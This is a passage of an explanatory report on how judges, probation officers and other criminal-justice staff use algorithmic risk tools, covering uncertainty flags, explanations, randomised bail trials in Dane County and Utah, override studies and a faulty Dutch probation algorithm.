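A simpler system could respond to the model's uncertainty without predicting anything about the person using it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. Selective abstention withholds a prediction that is too uncertain, so the professional decides alone. Selective friction shows the prediction with a yellow flag, which would work rather like the alerts in the chess experiment.

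They measure uncertainty by entropy, *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Entropy is 0 when the model's predicted probability of an offence is 0% or 100%, and 1 when it is 50%. If the agency sets the limit at 0.9, the system flags everyone whose predicted risk is between about 32% and 68%.

Estimates near 50% are often the wrong ones to flag. An official who detains people above a 30% risk should think hardest about a man at 29%, but the tool would not flag his case. It would flag a man at 50%, whom she should detain by her own threshold unless she learns something substantial in his favour. In the probation guidance, the "very high" band starts at 6.9%, where entropy is only 0.36, too low to trigger a flag. A flag for risk decisions should depend on how close the estimate is to the threshold for action, so someone has to choose that threshold first.

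Another drawback of abstention is that people from groups that are rare in the training data would more often get a decision made without the tool, because models tend to be less certain about them. Withholding a prediction helps only if the professional does better without it, and Sargeant and colleagues argue that there is often no good reason to assume so. They prefer the flag, mainly on legal grounds, but are unsure how it affects the quality of decisions.

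### Explanations

Developers often add explanations to help professionals judge whether to trust an output. A common kind lists which facts raised or lowered the score, and by how much. Such a list can prompt useful doubt if the professional can check one of the facts. In the earlier example, a clerk had mistakenly put another man's assault conviction on a probationer's record. The list would include the conviction, and the officer could compare it with the court papers. But if the facts were right and the model gave them the wrong weights, the list would look just as convincing, and she could not work out the right weights from her file.

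The evidence from healthcare is mixed. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Some studies it covers also linked reliance on AI to overreliance or other biases, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's output whether or not it was correct.

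Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), offer a reason for this, which they call a paradox. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants then saw an AI's answer, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong half the time, and could change their own. About half the participants also saw how the car's features had affected the AI's answer, and they found the AI more transparent.

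The researchers then estimated how perceived transparency was related to harmful changes of mind, in which someone switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Among people who trusted the AI's competence equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful changes (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes (+0.428 together). The overall relationship was therefore positive (0.173), and almost identical to the one for helpful changes (0.174). People who found the AI more transparent switched to its answers more often, but there was no sign that they were better at knowing when to switch.

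This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and they measured trust, responsibility and perceived transparency in a survey after the task. Someone who had followed the AI throughout might well describe it afterwards as clear and competent. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful changes was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The experiment makes it plausible that explanations reassure people too much, but it doesn't show that the explanations it tested made decisions worse.

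### How doubt gets lost

A tool can also be well calibrated without its uncertainty reaching the person making the decision. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) explains that engineers set the confidence level at which a system alerts police. If officers see only the alert, they can't tell a match that barely reached that level from a near-certain one.

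The loss can continue after the alert, because a rating can affect the records used in the next assessment. Suppose a tool puts a man's risk at 37.5% and labels him "high risk", so his probation office sees him every week. Another man, labelled "low risk", comes once a month. If both miss 5% of their appointments, the first will miss two or three in a year and the second will probably miss one or none. The next tool to assess them may count the missed appointments as evidence that the first man is less reliable. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn of this kind of loop, in which a higher risk rating leads to closer surveillance, which produces records that seem to confirm the rating.

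The PROBabLE Futures project has studied how such tools fit together in England and Wales. It found 70 AI tools in the criminal justice system, with 27 in use and about 34 on trial, according to Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026). Most were for policing and investigation, so their outputs can shape a case long before it reaches a judge or probation officer. The project's interim report, *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025), gives examples of how one tool's output can become another's input. Software might transcribe a recording and then translate or summarise the transcript, or it might pick out hate speech in a text and use the result to build a profile of an offender.

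In an invented version of the last example, a first tool finds a 60% chance that a man's messages contain hate speech. A second tool puts the risk of violence at 36% for people who write such messages and 16% for those who don't. Given the uncertainty about the messages, his risk is 0.6 × 36% + 0.4 × 16% = 28%. But the second tool accepts only a yes or no, so the first tool passes on a "yes", and the officer sees a risk of 36%. If the threshold for detention is 30%, she detains a man she should have released. Even if the second tool reported its own uncertainty perfectly, she would not learn that the chance of hate speech was only 60%.

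Words can lose their uncertainty in the same way. A witness says, "I think it might have been Danny." A summary records that she named Danny, and the next document describes him as the man she identified. In Statewatch's *England and Wales*, Taka says that generative AI could also add content to a witness statement, making a weak case look stronger and leading to a charge when the police should have taken no further action. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 policing tasks that language models could do and 17 risks they could create as a case progresses.

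A probation officer may be far down this chain. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues note that the Leveson Review, an independent review of the criminal courts, recommended that police and prosecutors use AI to summarise case files. These summaries could affect how much information she has when she writes a pre-sentence report for the judge. The judge might then be relying on a report based on a summary of a transcript, with no indication of how certain the contents of each document are.

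In *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement*, the project's full report, Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews with people in policing, prosecution, government and the technology industry. According to Northumbria University, the researchers found that the people meant to check a tool's output at each stage often don't really review it. They also warn that people may stop checking a tool that is almost always right, letting its rare errors pass into the next system. Reviewers would have a better chance of catching these errors if each tool passed on its probabilities and a link to the original evidence.

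### Caution and delay

Prompting doubt could make professionals defensive without making them more accurate. Fear of blame could lead a judge to detain a man because of a yellow flag, much as it led the officer in the earlier example to follow a recommendation to detain. The judge would be misreading the flag, because uncertainty about a "high risk" label is also a reason to doubt that the man is dangerous.

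In Noti and Chen's experiment, selective advice had the opposite effect, but the participants were online workers who faced no inquiry.

Doubt also takes time, but displaying uncertainty does not always slow people down. Cresswell and colleagues found no consistent effect on speed. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on MRI scans. When they could see the model's uncertainty, their average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds, and their trust in the AI rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. The display may have let them concentrate on the doubtful areas, but it may also have reassured them into checking less. Neither speed nor trust shows whether they caught more errors.

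A probation officer can follow up a tool's flags if they are as selective as ConfiDx's disagreements, which covered about a fifth of the cases and most of the errors. If the tool flags half her caseload, she will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

### Different kinds of doubt

A probability or a flag can show how much doubt there is, but the right response depends on where the doubt comes from. Researchers commonly distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of a model and its data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* describes another distinction, between a lack of evidence and conflicting evidence, and suggests clinicians may find it easier to interpret.

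A tool might put three men at the same 30% risk. One moved to the country last year and has almost no record there. Another has a long history of violence followed by six quiet years. The third closely resembles thousands of past offenders, 30% of whom offended again. The officer could ask for the first man's foreign records and find out what changed in the second man's life six years ago. She may learn very little from more research on the third. As Sargeant and colleagues point out, a person who takes over an uncertain prediction has no better access to the future than the model.

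If she had to decide at once, the earlier rule for weighing harms would treat all three men alike, because it depends only on the probability. The kind of doubt matters when she can wait. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* makes a similar point about lung cancer. When a prediction set contains more than one answer, the measurements are not enough to tell whether the patient will respond to treatment, so the doctor should monitor them more closely or order more tests, without changing the treatment.

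## Do judges decide better with risk tools?

Most of the experiments described so far used online participants or invented cases. American judges have used risk scores to help sentence real defendants since at least 2003, when Virginia introduced one, but researchers could usually only compare courts before and after they adopted a score. In 2017, Dane County in Wisconsin agreed to a more informative test, in which judges were shown the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of bail hearings for two and a half years.

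### The Dane County trial

The judge at these hearings, whom the county calls a "commissioner", chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial worked. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and other staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so a prosecutor could not steer a case into either group.

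In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the incident. So she often had information that the tool's nine factors did not include.

The main published analysis, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Their central table compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, which the researchers knew even when the judge did not.

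| Judge's decision | Tool recommended signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the printout** | | |
| Signature bond | 54.1% (510) | 20.7% (195) |
| Cash bail | 9.4% (89) | 15.8% (149) |
| **With the printout** | | |
| Signature bond | 57.3% (543) | 17.1% (162) |
| Cash bail | 7.4% (70) | 18.2% (173) |

The judge and the tool agreed in 69.9% of cases when she did not see its recommendation and in 75.5% when she did. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

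The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the tool's printout, but the printout changed who received it. When the tool recommended cash bail, she imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, she granted one in 85% of cases without the printout and 89% with it.

### Comparing errors that nobody can see

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. She can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, which the court will usually find out about, or impose cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, which nobody can observe. This is the selective labels problem again, but random assignment can help get around it.

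Let *s* be the share of defendants who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows *s*, but apart from chance it is the same in both groups, because the case numbers sorted people at random. Some of these defendants received a signature bond and did stay out of trouble. Their share, *v*, is on record. The rest received cash bail needlessly, and their share is *s* − *v*. When we subtract one group's needless cash bail from the other's, *s* cancels out:

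(*s* − *v*₁) − (*s* − *v*₀) = *v*₀ − *v*₁

Researchers can tell how many more or fewer mistakes the judge made with the printout than without it, but not how many she made in either group.

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge had no printout, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) when she had it. Needless cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share who received a signature bond and committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. In total, the judge's error rate was just under 2 percentage points lower with the printout.

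Chance could easily produce a difference that small. A simple 95% confidence interval from these counts runs from a 9-point drop in mistakes to a 5.5-point rise. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for defendants' age, record and other characteristics, which makes the estimates more precise. They found no significant change in the judge's errors about missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes, either overall or when they looked separately at men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants.

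The method assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the judge's decision. According to the trial's final report, the lawyers could see it too, so a defence lawyer might have told a client that he was "high risk". This would bias the comparison only if it changed how he behaved afterwards. A prosecutor could also have used the score to argue for cash bail, so the trial tested the effect of giving the tool to the lawyers as well as the judge.

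### The tool without the judge

The tool did not set bail alone for any group in the trial, but the data still put a limit on how well it could have done. In the group without the printout, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, so we know how they behaved after release. Suppose 137 of them stayed out of trouble. The tool would have imposed cash bail on all 137 needlessly. It would also have given signature bonds to 89 people on whom the judge imposed cash bail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, the tool would have imposed cash bail needlessly on 48 more people than the judge did.

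Using bounds of this sort, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, without clearly preventing more misconduct. Whether the judge's decisions were better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For violent crime, the data favour the judge if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent offence. The official in the earlier example, who weighed offences and needless detentions 7 to 3, has a ratio of 0.43, so she should prefer the judge. For missed hearings, the data favour the judge if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who misses a hearing. Below those ratios, the comparison is inconclusive. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the tool.

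The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to decide each case. Its decisions would also have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge's did. This is weak evidence about current models, especially ones that could read the police officer's account.

Another option is to show the judge the tool only in cases where it helps. The best rule the researchers found was to show it for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag, but this would have cut her error rate for new crimes by only about one percentage point.

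### Results from the full trial

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covered all the cases and reached similar conclusions. It found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. The shift was larger than average for some defendants. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58% received a signature bond without the printout and 45% with it. Most of that difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less.

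These changes had no detectable effect on outcomes. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. Violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended and racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. People with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that cash bail changed few defendants' behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way under either. If that is right, even a perfect prediction of who would offend could not have reduced crime much.

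Some people in the trial were arrested again, and each new case was randomly assigned separately. Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility*, used this to follow 4,445 people through up to three arrests. They estimated that defendants would commit more new crimes in total if the judge always saw the PSA than if she never did. This was the only statistically significant result among 24 estimated effects on misconduct. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 24 would be significant by chance even if the PSA had no effect, so this is not much evidence of harm.

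The county expanded its use of the PSA without waiting for these results. In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

### How much a null result can rule out

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the 1,891-case trial as reasonably powered and infer from its null result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. With about 945 cases in each group and new crimes in roughly 27% of them, a simple comparison has the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5.7 percentage points. But the printout raised agreement by only 5.6 points, so almost every extra agreement would have had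 to prevent an offence to change crime by that much.

A realistic effect would be much smaller. If cash bail deters 5% of defendants from offending, and the printout leads judges to impose it in an extra 5.6% of cases without regard to who can be deterred, the printout prevents an offence in 5% × 5.6% = 0.28% of cases. A trial would need nearly 400,000 cases in each group to detect that reliably. So the Dane County results rule out a large effect on crime, but not a small benefit or harm.

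The printout could still have improved decisions without changing crime, for example by sparing more harmless people from cash bail. Comparing errors could reveal such an improvement, but the trial was also too small to measure a change of a percentage point or two in the error rate.

The small number of judges is a separate limitation that more defendants would not remove. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same judge deciding cases in both groups. This prevents differences between judges from distorting the comparison, but it reveals little about how a stricter or less experienced judge would use the tool. A judge who sees the printout in every second case may also start applying the tool's logic to the rest, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to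 simulate several judges with different shares of the cases and study how such trial design choices can bias the measured effect.

A second trial, in four Utah counties, shows how much the setting matters. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests. Judges made the first bail decision without a hearing, after reading the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. In half the cases, they also had the PSA.

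In Utah, the judges were much harsher than the tool. With the PSA, the share of all cases in which they imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release fell from 52.7% to 46.1%, and the share of people they released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%. Since the PSA made these judges more lenient, it looks better the more weight one gives to the harm of cash bail. At some weightings the data favour the judges with the PSA, and at others the comparison is ambiguous or favours the judges without it.

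Imai and colleagues add that a risk score doesn't measure how cash bail would change a defendant's behaviour. Bail might stop one man from offending but make no difference to another who is just as risky. A third might offend only because of bail, perhaps after losing his job while in jail.

### Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia has a longer record of using risk scores, in sentencing. Its legislature wanted to send fewer low-risk people to prison, and judges received a risk score with a recommendation they were free to ignore. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the score, but that adopting it did not detectably reduce imprisonment or improve public safety. According to an abstract of the study in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), people with higher scores received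 longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones, with no net reduction in incarceration.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when a judge would depart from the recommendations. The first three were associated with leniency, but black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the recommendations implied.

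Some of these departures may have been reasonable. Young people reoffend more, so youth can raise a score, but many judges think a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old. A judge who gives the 19-year-old a shorter sentence may agree with the tool about his risk but consider him less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the judges did have objectives other than preventing reoffending. A legitimate objective that would explain the longer sentences for black defendants is much harder to find.

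Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. The legislature might well have accepted that trade, so this evidence suggests that the judges' discretion kept it from getting the policy it wanted. However, because of the selective labels problem, Stevenson and Doleac had to assume that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so the simulation may understate the increase in reoffending.

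From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study found that bail practices changed substantially at first, but that releases rose only slightly and judges gradually returned to their old habits. In 2019, Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation to release without money bail more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. In a 2018 brief, Stevenson and Doleac concluded that the effects of risk tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

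### Pooled results from many courts

The most favourable figures come from a 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which pooled 22 observational studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report its estimates as odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. If a court would jail 40% of defendants and see 30% reoffend without a risk tool, those ratios imply that with one it would jail about 30% and see about 27% reoffend.

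But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Courts also usually make other changes when they adopt a tool, and a county already trying to jail fewer people would probably do so without one. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, releases rose after a set of reforms that included the PSA. Arnold Ventures paid for the tool's development and might have preferred to credit it, but its *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* acknowledges that the tool's influence is hard to separate from that of the other changes.

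The randomised trials avoid this problem, so they deserve more weight. But the trials so far tested a single tool, and in Dane County the judges were already fairly lenient. The pooled studies cover other tools and courts, and some of those courts may have had more room to improve.

### When overrides help

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which is a strong argument for discouraging overrides. They also looked for what set the other 10% apart. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers searched case reports for details the algorithm had not used, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation, and then trained a model to predict each group's decisions. The extra details improved the model's predictions for the judges who beat the algorithm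 but worsened them for the judges who did not.

The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not particularly predictive, even though it sounds like a reason to expect someone to miss court. Both groups had private information, and the successful judges seem to have known which parts of it mattered. However, the study covered only 62 judges, and the successful 10% were only about six people, so it is hard to be sure which of their habits made the difference.

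In Dane County, by contrast, the judge's decisions were more accurate than the tool's recommendations, at least if the aim is to avoid needless cash bail. When she had the tool's printout, she went against it 232 times, and in 162 of those cases she gave a signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail. If overrides had been banned, many harmless people would have faced cash bail.

The same rule would have had the opposite effect in Utah, where almost nine in ten overrides were towards cash bail. So an override rate, like the agreement rates discussed earlier, doesn't show whether judges are deciding well. A supervisor would also have to know which way the overrides went and what happened to the people concerned.

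### Do judges rely too much on the tool?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from these studies does not suggest overreliance, and that this should ease fears of automation bias. They report that Dane County judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that is how often the judge agreed with the tool when she had *not* seen its recommendation. When she had the printout, she agreed 75.5% of the time, and most of that agreement would have happened anyway.

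The correction helps their argument in one way, because it shows that the tool changed few decisions. A judge who overrides a quarter of recommendations is not deferring to all of them. In Virginia, the tool's influence on judges declined over time, but it would have increased if judges had been growing complacent.

But a judge can override a tool often and still follow it in many of the cases where it is wrong. In Dane County, the printout led the judge to agree with the tool in about 53 more of 948 cases. If 27 of those changes corrected a mistake and 26 replaced a good decision with a bad one, her error rate would hardly have changed. An unchanged error rate could therefore mean that the tool had little effect on her accuracy in any kind of case, or that it helped and misled her about equally often. The pathologists described earlier would also have looked nearly unaffected if researchers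 had counted only their total errors.

The averages can also hide deference in particular kinds of case. The drop from 58% to 45% in signature bonds for people who scored 5 is a large effect on a group with a lot to lose. If a judge defers mainly when a score is high, her overall agreement rate will barely change.

Effects on different groups can cancel out in the same way. In the early Dane County data, Imai and colleagues found signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. Among non-white women, 17 of 81 received cash bail without the printout and 6 of 73 with it. The numbers are small and come from one of several comparisons, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. If the pattern is real, the tool widened an existing gap between men and women while leaving the overall rate of cash bail unchanged.

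There is also weak evidence that judges may defer more over time. Jiang and colleagues found that the printout had a slightly larger effect on the judge's decision at a person's second arrest if the judge had also seen one at the first. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and the evidence from Virginia suggests the opposite.

None of these studies measured whether judges looked less carefully at the rest of the case once they had a score. If judges did, their error rates could stay the same until a case in which they skipped an important fact.

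## What happens when probation, prison, police and child protection staff use risk tools?

A judge can usually set a risk score aside without asking anyone, but a federal probation officer in the United States needs a supervisor's approval to do so. A child protection team may have only minutes to decide whether to investigate a report about a family. These staff have less independence than judges and often less time, so we might expect them to defer more to their tools. Their agencies' records show how often they depart from a tool and in which direction, but it is harder to find out whether they were right to do so.

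### Overrides in US federal supervision

Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which scores a person on 15 factors and assigns one of four categories, from low to high. The category guides how closely the officer supervises that person. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the category for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of these overrides moved the person to a higher category.

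Almost half of the overrides followed a policy that allowed officers to raise the risk category of people convicted of sex offences. Officers put 93% of the people they raised under this policy in the highest category. Most of the other overrides were discretionary, and for these the officer had to write a justification. A supervisor had to approve both kinds of override.

The overrides made prediction worse. Among people whose categories were overridden, the PCRA's original categories had an AUC of 0.67 for rearrest within two years, compared with 0.56 for the officers' categories. Discretionary overrides lowered the AUC less, from 0.67 to 0.63. The sex offence overrides lowered it to 0.51, because they put almost everyone in the same category and so left little basis for ranking people by risk.

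More than half of the reasons officers gave for discretionary overrides concerned things the PCRA had already counted, such as drug problems and criminal record. Supervisors approved this double counting, which was described earlier. Some officers gave a reason that had little to do with risk. They chose a higher category to reflect the extra work a case would involve, for example when a court had ordered electronic monitoring.

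These figures may be unfair to the officers, because closer supervision might prevent offences. Suppose an officer correctly judges that 100 men rated "low" each have a 30% risk, and moves them to "high", where they are supervised more closely. If this halves their risk, police will arrest 15 of them. That is a low rate for the highest category, so her overrides will look like mistakes even though they prevented 15 men from offending.

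Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the rearrest rate among people with overrides was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted categories. But the two rates had to be the same, since they cover the same people and the same arrests. The comparison doesn't show how many arrests there would have been with lighter supervision.

The study also counted any new arrest except for technical violations. An officer who raises the supervision level of a man convicted of child abuse is probably worried about another offence of that kind, not about shoplifting. Even if such an offence is unlikely, the harm it would do could justify close supervision. However, Cohen and colleagues cite research showing that the PCRA predicts violent reoffending among people convicted of sex offences, and that police rearrest many of them less often than other people under supervision. The federal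 system has since told officers to complete a thorough background investigation before assigning these people a supervision level.

Excessive caution can't be the whole problem with overrides. In a Canadian study by Guay and Parent that Cohen and colleagues review, officers lowered the risk level of 144 people and raised it for 93. After these changes, the risk levels were still worse at distinguishing who in this group would reoffend, as measured by the AUC.

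### Parole officers in Georgia

Parole officers in Georgia sometimes chose closer or lighter supervision than their risk tool recommended. The tool gives each person a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision up to 5, high supervision from 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 people for whom a one-point difference in score would have changed the recommendation. Officers followed the recommendation in 74% of these cases, chose closer supervision in 15% and lighter supervision in 11%.

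Within three years, police had rearrested 62% of the people whose officers followed the recommendation, 55% of those supervised more closely than recommended and 63% of those supervised less closely. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that closer supervision was associated with a rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower. They found no significant change for lighter supervision, which suggests that officers could save time by supervising some people less closely, with little effect on rearrests.

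They conclude that the officers were good at choosing whom to supervise more closely. They also argue that closer supervision probably had a larger benefit than they estimated, because officers would have picked people more likely to reoffend. But the people picked were slightly older than the others and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences, which usually mean a lower chance of rearrest. They also had more convictions for violence, so officers may have been choosing people who were less likely to offend but would do more harm if they did. In that case, the estimate could overstate the benefit.

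So both studies found fewer arrests among people whom officers had moved up than among the people the researchers compared them with. Cohen and colleagues took this to mean that officers had misjudged the risk, while Assamidanov and Powell took it to mean that supervision had worked. Either explanation could be right in either place. (Cohen and Lowenkamp worked for the office that administers the PCRA, and Powell for the department that employs Georgia's parole officers.)

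Georgia's data might settle the matter, because Assamidanov and Powell report that officers were matched with parolees at random. Researchers could compare the whole caseloads of officers who often chose closer supervision with those of officers who rarely did, much as Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient bail judges. The published estimates instead compare parolees who received an override with those who did not.

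### What a high agreement rate can hide

Staff override two Spanish systems much less often. Police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The audit group Eticas reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's rating in about 95% of cases. Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to assess prisoners, including those being considered for parole. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2021 that staff changed its result in about 3% of cases.

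A rate like this limits how many errors staff can be correcting. If a tool puts 20% of people in the wrong category and staff change the category of 3%, at least 17% are still in the wrong one. But the rate, like the agreement rates discussed earlier, doesn't show whether staff are deferring to the tool.

The rules for overrides also affect the rate. VioGén has allowed officers to raise a rating but not to lower it. Suppose officers think the rating is too low in 5% of cases and too high in another 15%. They agree with it in 80% of cases, but the recorded agreement rate will be 95%.

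Staff can also disagree with a tool without overriding it. Probation and prison staff often fill in the answers from which the tool calculates its score. An officer who thinks someone is dangerous can choose the harsher answer when the right one is unclear, and then accept the score. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers might do this if their agency banned overrides. The agency's records would then show no disagreement with the tool, but its data on drug use or employment would become less reliable.

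### The Dutch probation service's faulty tool

In February 2026, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms") that the probation service had used a tool called the OXREC for more than seven years without noticing that the tool's software was wrong. Probation staff must complete the OXREC when they advise prosecutors and courts about a suspect or convicted person. It uses 13 characteristics to estimate the person's chance of reoffending within two years. Staff completed it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

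The OXREC has separate formulas for prisoners and for people who are not in prison, and the software had swapped them. This made the estimates too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else. The software also gave drug problems too little weight, using 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the calculation for general reoffending. Both errors had been there since the tool was introduced in 2018.

The service had also left out two of the original characteristics without recalculating the weights of the others. One was severe mental illness, so the tool scored everyone as if they had none. The other was migration background. To avoid treating people differently by ethnicity, the service gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners used to build the tool were migrants.

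The Inspectorate simulated every combination of answers to see what difference the problems made. For general reoffending, about 21% of the combinations fell in the wrong risk category, with 14% too low and 7% too high. For violent reoffending, about 6% fell in the wrong category. Some combinations are much more common than others, so these percentages are not the shares of real people placed in the wrong category. The Inspectorate did not examine how much the errors changed the service's advice or the courts' decisions.

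Staff had little chance of noticing the errors from their own cases. For general reoffending, the estimates were typically wrong by about 5 or 6 percentage points. Suppose the tool gave 34% for a certain kind of person when the true rate was 39%. To measure the true rate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, staff would need to know the outcomes of about 366 such people (1.96² × 0.39 × 0.61 / 0.05²). Dutch probation staff often never learn whether the people they assess reoffend. The service saw the OXREC partly as a remedy for this, because it would tell staff how similar people had behaved.

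The software also did not show staff which characteristics had raised or lowered a person's score, although the formulas were public. A member of staff who suspected that a prisoner's score was too low would have had to check the calculation to trace the problem to a swapped formula.

Some of the service's training instead gave staff reasons to doubt their own judgement. An internal podcast told them that it was as reliable as tossing a coin. The podcast also suggested that if the OXREC gave a "low" risk and they thought "medium", they could check whether the score was only a point or two below "medium" and adjust their judgement to take account of that. Other training material said that the tool should not replace their judgement and that they could depart from its rating.

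Staff had to give reasons for departing from the OXREC. The software automatically put the OXREC result into their report, then immediately prompted them for their final judgement. The Inspectorate interviewed five staff, some of whom said that the tool carried as much weight as their own assessment, that they had to think less because of it, or that it could decide a doubtful case. Others said they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could certainly depart from it.

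Overall, staff reached the same risk category as the OXREC in 78% of cases. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OXREC score and the person's criminal history were the strongest influences on the final judgement, but judgements could also correlate strongly with the score because staff considered many of the facts used to calculate it.

The published figures don't show how far the 22% of cases where staff disagreed with the tool overlap with the roughly 21% where the simulation put people in the wrong category. If these were the same cases, staff would have been catching nearly every error, but if the disagreements were unrelated to the errors, only about 5% of cases would have had both.

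The service could have checked the tool by counting staff overrides separately for prisoners and for other people. If staff had been raising the estimates for prisoners and lowering them for others, a manager who saw those counts might have suspected an error in the formulas. But no single person or body was responsible for the algorithms, and the service did not regularly validate them or run enough software tests to detect the mistake.

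The Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2026) set out the government's response in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, which announced that the probation service would pause the OXREC from 12 February. Staff would keep using their structured questionnaire, and measures such as review by a colleague would replace the tool as a check on their judgement. The service had already corrected the OXREC's swapped formulas and planned to resume using it after further improvements.

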